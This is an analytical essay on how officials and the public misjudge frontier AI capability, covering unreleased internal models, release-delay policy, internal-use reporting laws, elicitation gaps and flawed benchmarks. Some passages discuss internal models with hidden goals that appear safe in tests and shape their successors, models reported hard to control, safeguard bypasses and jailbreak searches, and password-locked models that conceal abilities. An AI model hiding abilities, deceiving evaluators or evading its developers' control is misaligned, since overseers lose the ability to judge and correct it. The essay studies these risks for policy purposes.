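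When progress speeds up, outsiders also find out late. Suppose public models are two months behind internal ones when the time it takes internal capability to double suddenly falls from four months to two. The internal system goes from 1.4 times as capable as the public one to 1.7 times after one month and twice after two. Public models still improve at the old rate during those two months, so an official who tracks only released systems sees no acceleration.

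The gap between the capabilities AI companies use internally and those the public sees may already be growing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. If companies kept their release delays the same, faster progress would have widened the gap.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) that the delay between internal use and public release may lengthen. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces, legal questions and skills that customers want but AI researchers do not need, such as designing slides. A company racing to build better AI may prefer to spend that effort on research. It may also think that releasing models that replace workers will provoke the government, but that using them privately will not.

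*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's evidence that companies are becoming less dependent on outside users. According to a leaked investor letter, roughly a third of Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The increase suggests that internal use is becoming more valuable, but customers still account for the other two-thirds, so Anthropic has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

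### What outsiders learn about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report was based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Staff were debating whether to use future models only internally, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

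The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, and neither company disputed in its quoted reply that such models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. But the sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is too vague to convert into a number of months or doublings. Employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may be more alarmed than their colleagues.

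Companies announce some of what their unreleased models do. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems. Axios also attributed some serious security incidents to unreleased models. News about systems people have never used can therefore make them more worried about AI.

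Such news can correct an underestimate or replace it with an overestimate. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the best internal model has a lead of three and a half months, so it is 1.8 times as capable as the best public one. An official who assumes a two-month lead will estimate 1.4 times, which is 77% of the true figure. If the official then hears about the Riemann proof and guesses that internal models are four times as capable, the new estimate will be more than twice the true figure. The proof shows that the model is extremely good at mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could attack a power grid or evade its developers' control. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so the public may hear about a model's best results and not its failures.

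### The dispute over delayed release

Developers and governments often hold a model back until they think it is safe for the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*), argues that the delay can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

The post imagines a company using an internal model to build a more capable successor. If the internal model has goals its developers did not intend, or secretly serves a small group of people, it may pass on those goals or that loyalty. The successor might take over only after its public release, but by then it could be too late to intervene. It might have learned to appear safe during tests, or be so useful that competition pushes the company to release it anyway. Delaying the public release does not stop the internal model from shaping its successor.

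The delay keeps the public and most officials from seeing how quickly AI is improving. The post also argues that wide access spreads power among more people and lets outside researchers use better models for safety work. According to the post, giving access to a few partners probably doesn't achieve most of this. It recommends delaying public release only when companies also slow development and internal use.

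The clearest objection to early release is misuse. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because wide access to its hacking abilities could have helped attackers. The post rates the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. According to the post, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because public use also reveals risks and helps defenders prepare.

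Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on many kinds of request, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. According to the America First Policy Institute, the export controls imposed after the launch followed a demonstration that users could bypass the safeguards. This makes Anthropic's caution look more reasonable, but it also suggests that wider scrutiny can uncover weaknesses that a company's own testing program misses.

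According to the post, the biggest downside of early release may be that it speeds up rivals' AI research. Competitors could use a public model to automate research or train their own systems on its outputs, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. A company could block requests for help with advanced AI research, though the post's argument doesn't rely on this working perfectly. The post's guess is still that release is better on balance, but this depends heavily on whether the public and governments would act on what they learned. If they didn't, early release would accelerate AI without making anyone more careful.

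### Waiting periods before a model builds its successor

An alternative to delaying a model's release is to delay its use in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

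Patel would add the condition that the public must have had access to a model for at least 90 days before that model helps build its successor. The company could take as long as it needed to prepare safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, which would partly address the concern about rivals. Patel argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should not trust that model to build a more powerful one.

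The dates for Mythos show how much the proposals differ. This calculation measures time from 24 February, treats Fable 5 as the public version and does not account for its suspension.

| Rule | Earliest use in building more capable models |
|---|---|
| No waiting period | 24 February |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September |

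Amodei's rule would have let Anthropic use Mythos Preview to develop its successor before the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, whereas Patel's would have given the public three months with the model first. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would probably have released the model sooner, because delaying release would also have delayed its research. That incentive would narrow the gap between internal use and public release, but it could also tempt a company to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

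Patel's comparison between public release and AI research is less convincing for misuse. A company may reasonably trust a few hundred screened researchers with a model that it would not give to millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons. The comparison is more convincing when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model with hidden goals could do more damage inside a research program than in chats with the public. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's argument persuasive but doubted that 90 days without trouble would show that a model was safe to use in building its successor. A model could behave well with ordinary users and still misbehave when given access to training systems.

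Lifland estimated that applying a 60- to 90-day wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Applying Anthropic's 14-day wait over the same period would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

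Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. Häggström assumes, for illustration, six more generations of Claude, and six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

A waiting period slows the growth of true danger, but it improves people's perception of that danger only if someone outside the company learns during the wait what the new model can do.

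### What companies must report about internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain that the plan must cover the risk of a model getting around its developers' oversight. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the authorities a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

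Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in the two laws. Neither law defines "extensively" or specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure between summaries. The summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent checks. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a model can become much more capable without causing an incident.

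Quarterly reporting can also miss the entire period in which a model is secret. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement. If a company reports every 91 days and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, there is a 54% chance that no report will fall within the first 42 days of use. With monthly reporting, at least one report would always fall within those 42 days.

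The European rules are less clear about internal use. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models, but they owe a detailed report on the model only when they place it on the market. Before that, regulators rely mainly on the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

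In June 2026, the US government created a voluntary program under Executive Order 14409 that gives officials early access to powerful models. The program covers models that companies plan to release to partners, so the America First Policy Institute warns that it may miss those that stay internal. To close this loophole, the institute suggests that the government could extend the program to internal models, require companies to give agencies access as soon as a model matches or exceeds the company's previous best, or have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly. The reports would include test scores, security weaknesses and the computing power devoted to internal use.

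Delaney and colleagues propose that companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would describe what the model could do, any signs it might misbehave, and the systems and permissions it has. It would also record how far AI has automated the company's research, which could warn governments that progress is about to speed up. The sections on malicious employees would go only to regulators, because publishing them could help someone evade the company's security.

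Amodei's November essay proposes extending the government's blocking power, as set out in the June proposal, to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

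These measures would inform different people. A confidential report could cut an agency's information delay from months to days without informing voters or other governments. Evaluators inside a company could check its claims directly, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.

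## Tests that understate what a model can do

Evaluators with complete access to a company's internal models can still underestimate them, because a test shows only as much ability as the evaluators manage to bring out. They use prompts, tools, extra computation and training to do this, which is called elicitation.

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. If a model fails, evaluators learn only that it could not do it with the instructions, tools and time they provided. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, leaving aside lucky guesses and faulty tests, such as those whose answers leaked into the training data.

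The true figure depends on who is using the model, since an intelligence agency can get more out of it than a bored teenager. Let S(e) be the score under elicitation method e, and let A(b) be the best score anyone could get from the same model with a budget of b, counting money, time and skill:

A(b) = max S(e), over all methods e that cost no more than b.

The elicitation gap is A(b) − S(e₀), where e₀ is the method the evaluators used. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks in a company's tests, but a criminal group with $10,000 and a month could get it to complete 60. The gap for that group is 20 points. If the evaluators spent far more than the group could, the gap might be negative.

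According to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly test what someone with given resources could achieve with a model in a given time, because it has become so hard to find the limit of what a model can do.

### Raising a score without a new model

Prompts and the code around a model can make a large difference to how well it performs. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, by changing the prompt and code it used with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) put this about 15 points above the previous best, for under $8 a task. Users' skill matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as brilliant at hard problems but bad at working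 out what the user wants, and so most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence.

Tools can turn a model that only writes text into one that investigates. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 and used it for espionage.

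Models also often do better with more computation per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no extra skill. A test that stops at 10 million tokens may therefore understate what an attacker who can pay for more could do.

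Several attempts can also succeed where one fails. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. This matters most for tasks like hacking, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

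In practice, repeated attempts are often not independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have reached 96% within four, so many of the tasks it still failed were probably beyond it. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Within four attempts, Astra solved 93% of the tasks it had failed on the first, compared with 29% for Sol. However, a single attempt understated the two models' four-attempt scores by similar amounts, about 11 percentage points for Astra and 13 for Sol.

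Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means giving it a little more training on a narrow skill. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares fine-tuning with prompts, tools and other techniques in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. If a tool raises a score from 40% to 50%, and a model with five times the training computation would also have scored 50%, the tool's gain is 5.

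Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results rather than running new experiments. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are historical, and a technique that helps with one task may do nothing for another. Standard tools and prompting methods now come with almost every system, so adding them helps less than it did in 2023. Goemans and colleagues think, however, that complex systems, such as teams of agents with many tools, may bring larger gains as the underlying models improve.

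### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 70% does not mean the model solved 70% of the games.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The only difference was the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do.

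On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. When staff looked at its games, they found that the test harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Fixing both problems nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut its output to a sixth.

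| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (best score on each) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 1.4 |

The comparison is good evidence that the standard score understates what these models can do when they retain their own reasoning. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so it makes more sense to see the standard setup as a handicap than the adapted one as a boost.

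However, the harness does not explain GPT-6 Astra's whole score, because the same two settings only got GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3%. Astra needed both a better model and a harness that let it remember. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness alone in its headline.

Choices that an evaluator might consider minor also affect how much of a model's ability a test elicits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, and the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort. On the adapted setup, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. An evaluator who had run only the standard setup at low effort would have reported less than a fifth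 of the score the model reached on the adapted setup.

The setup can change which company seems to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on ARC Prize's main results page, *Results*, with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. The same page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The July figure comes from the standard setup, while the September figure matches the adapted setup. Reading them as a single series would suggest a jump of 92 points in eight weeks, but the rise on the standard setup was 55 points.

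A regulator cannot use the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra to estimate how much dangerous ability other tests miss. ARC-AGI-3 rewards memory over many moves, so a harness that discards memory lowers scores unusually far. It would probably lower them much less on a test that asks single questions about biology. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike an attack on a real company. And because scores cannot exceed 100%, even the adapted score might understate ability that harder games would reveal.

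### Whether training can recover hidden abilities

When a model scores low on a test, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacks the ability or is just not using it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use a particular ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew each model had the ability, and tried to recover it without the password.

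Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked ability fully. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, including some with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, often worked even when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers.

This suggests evaluators should fine-tune a model before concluding it is incapable, which may not take much data. But fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which will be hardest to get when a model is better at the task than any human. The researchers also created the locks with a round of training, and concealment that arises in some other way could be harder to undo. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

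### Abilities that people discover after release

A company usually tests a model most intensively before release, but people keep finding better ways to use it for as long as it is available. A decision-maker who relies on the original test can come to underestimate what the model can do, even if the model never changes.

When the delay in perception starts depends on whether the better method already existed at release. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published its analysis of the two settings on 29 July, but users of ChatGPT and Codex had those settings from the start. For anyone who judged the model by its ARC-AGI-3 score, true capability was high at release and perceived capability rose to match it 20 days later, which is an ordinary information delay. But when Poetiq invented a new way of prompting GPT-5.2, people became able to do more with the model. A forecaster should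 raise R(t) on the date of the invention and count the delay from then.

Outside developers may find such methods before the company does. Developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, at least 40 days after the model scored 30.16% on the leaderboard. They may have used a different set of games, so the difference between the scores is not a reliable measure of how much the leaderboard result understates the model's ability.

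Suppose that better software and cheaper computation double what an attacker can get from an unchanged model every 12 months, a rate invented for illustration. A test result that was accurate at release would be 71% of what an attacker could get after six months, 50% after a year and 25% after two. If the company repeated the test every three months with the best current methods, its latest result would always be at least 84%.

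Goemans and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing. They divide the improvements that come from outside a model into gains from computation, from surrounding systems and from restricted assets, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. They suggest that developers watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, then retest released models. Forecasting could also help, especially for gains from computation, which seem to follow regular trends and are easier to predict than gains from better systems.

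Restricted assets are the hardest case, because a developer cannot test a model with data it does not have. The paper cites Davidson and colleagues, who found that specialized data can improve performance as much as training with a thousand times more computation. But only a few organizations hold such assets, so this hidden ability matters mainly for what governments could do.

A late discovery also leaves fewer options. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. Published methods spread easily too, because anyone can copy them.

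One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any technique can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models might be enough. Goemans and colleagues agree that such controls remain important, but argue that better techniques let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level stays the same. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved from model developers to others. The position paper reports no new measurements, so it is better evidence that these gains exist than of how large they are.

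### Safety margins in company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 7 of the 12 companies' published policies included capability elicitation, meaning that the company intends to test its models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not include it.

Companies can also use the safety buffer described earlier to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, or they can repeat their tests at fixed intervals. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computation with improvements in training methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy in late 2025 required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months'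 worth of new elicitation methods.

The compute-based steps look small next to the gains Davidson and colleagues found. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, so one new technique could take a model past Anthropic's fourfold step. Two fivefold gains that multiplied together would equal a 25-fold increase. The time limits exist partly to catch such gains, but more gains can build up within each limit when progress speeds up.

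A buffer has to cover the elicitation gap and any growth before the next test. Suppose a company sounds the alarm when measured capability reaches 1/k of the dangerous level. If true capability is g times the measured figure and doubles every T months, and the company tests every n months, the alarm is sure to come in time only if

g × 2^(n/T) ≤ k.

For example, a company might set its alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level (k = 4) and test every four months. If capability doubles every four months, it can grow by a factor of 2 between tests, which leaves room for a twofold elicitation gap. If the doubling time falls to two months, capability can grow by a factor of 4 between tests. That uses up the whole buffer, so the company would have to elicit the model's full capability in every test.

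The elicitation gap also varies too much between models for one fixed allowance. As a rough test on the ARC-AGI-3 results, suppose an evaluator had added 30 points to every standard score. That would have covered the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol and, barely, for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would have fallen 7 points short for GPT-6 Astra and almost 18 short for Gemini 4 Argon. A fixed multiplier works no better. Multiplying by 1.4, which fits GPT-6.2 Astra, would have given 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, half its actual score, while multiplying by 2.9, which fits Sol, would have given 181% for GPT-6 Astra.

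ARC-AGI-3 scores do not measure danger, so these numbers should not go into a safety policy. But they give little reason to trust a margin that a company sets once and applies to every model and test. A better margin would depend on how much the score rose when evaluators last tried harder. It should be wide if ten times the computation still produces a large improvement, and can be narrower if several independent teams have tried different methods and gained almost nothing.

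### When evaluators get more out of a model than attackers can

Strong elicitation can make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards in its public products to measure how well it could attack known software flaws. The model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test and 42.4% on the ExploitGym test. As noze points out, the public cannot use that version. An official who assumed that any subscriber could get the same results would overestimate the danger, though the scores are more relevant to what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

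Expert engineers with a large budget may also build a harness that few criminals could match. In one ARC Prize experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

There is also a good case for a deliberately plain test. After OpenAI published its higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. If every developer tuned its own harness, a higher score might reflect more engineering effort rather than a better model. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, so readers can compare models without company-specific settings and also see what each model can do with them.

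Better elicitation can cost less, though. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run on the standard one. On the games it solved with both setups, it used about half as many tokens with the adapted one. An attacker would have no reason to choose the weaker and more expensive method.

Attackers also get better at using a model after its release. Suppose that at release evaluators can get twice as much out of a model as attackers can, and that attackers' results then double every year. The evaluators' score would overstate the danger for the first year and understate it after that.

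## Benchmarks and published indicators that mislead in either direction

Most people learn how capable AI is from published benchmark scores, productivity studies, and estimates of how much computation went into a model. These indicators can mislead even when evaluators have gotten the best performance they can from a model.

A benchmark score will be too high if the model saw the answers during training and too low if the grader rejects correct answers, so people can overestimate or underestimate the model's danger. A score can also be accurate but measure something other than what readers think. If a model passes coding tests with code that nobody would use, people who treat the score as a measure of usefulness will overestimate the model. If a law uses training computation to measure danger, regulators may overlook a dangerous model that needed little of it. When a test becomes too easy,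 scores stop rising even if models keep improving, so people underestimate the danger.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, has had all of these problems. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before a human fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

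When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it had three engineers review each candidate task to remove faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

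In 49 of these, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found hard, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if every other task was sound, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

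These faults lower scores, but models had also seen some of the tasks in training, and this contamination raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task when given a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an unstated requirement that it remembered from the project's history.

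OpenAI gave examples of contamination but did not estimate how many points it added to scores. The company also had a commercial reason to drop a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. Still, it reported contamination in its own model and published examples that others can check.

The two errors do not reliably cancel out. Suppose a model can fix 85% of the issues, but the 82 faulty tasks accept only a memorized fix. If the model has memorized 31 of those, it scores 77%. A weaker model that can fix only 75% of the issues would get the same score if it had memorized 73. A reader could not tell from the scores that the first model was ten points better.

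Faulty tasks also lower the highest score a model can fairly reach. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's statement. A forecaster who saw only these scores could easily have mistaken the benchmark's limit for a limit on AI. The failure rate fell by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%. But if 16.4% of the tasks were impossible, failures on the sound tasks fell by more than two-thirds, from 8.7% of the benchmark to 2.7%. That drop is an upper limit, since models passed some faulty tasks from memory.

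OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%.

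These errors can affect safety decisions as well as rankings. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model needs. It tracks coding ability under that framework and warns that flawed evaluations can distort the case that a model is safe.

### Whether people would use the code

A fix can pass sound tests and still be unusable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject about half the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the benchmark score was 24 percentage points higher than the share of fixes maintainers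 would accept.

Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, and others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so the result is much stronger evidence about how useful the code was as submitted than about what the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

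How much to discount the score depends on the use. Untidy code matters to a company that has to maintain its software for ten years, but probably not to a criminal who needs an attack to work once.

METR also checked 31 fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this result, asked a different question. It looked at tasks OpenAI's model found hard and asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix. METR asked whether maintainers would accept the particular fixes that had failed, and a fix can be bad even when the test is also bad. With only 27 tasks, METR's result is also compatible with tests rejecting valid fixes on anywhere from almost zero to 19% of tasks.

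### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark, but their answers can also be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

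The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers were clearly too optimistic.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

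METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

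Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks in the 60% group, the trial will measure an average saving of only 27%. If they hold back all of them, it will measure 10%. The more people depend on AI, the harder it becomes to find anyone willing to work without it, so this kind of trial may underestimate the time saved by a wider margin as AI becomes more useful.

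Programmers' impressions in early 2025 overstated how much AI helped them. The 19% slowdown describes tools from the first half of 2025, so anyone who still quotes it in late 2026 is probably underestimating current tools.

### Code written and software released

Another approach is to count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, so that the comparison group would be less likely to be using AI already. The effect shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product:

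| Activity | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study's best-known comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, but the two figures cover slightly different sets of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%.

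Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is. If X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1, then output is

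Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising X to 2.8 while H stays at 1 raises output by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps might be bad, or people might need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

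Someone who tracked lines of code would greatly overestimate how much AI had changed the software people use. But counting software releases could understate the danger just as badly, because attackers can use AI without publishing an app, and a company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for customers.

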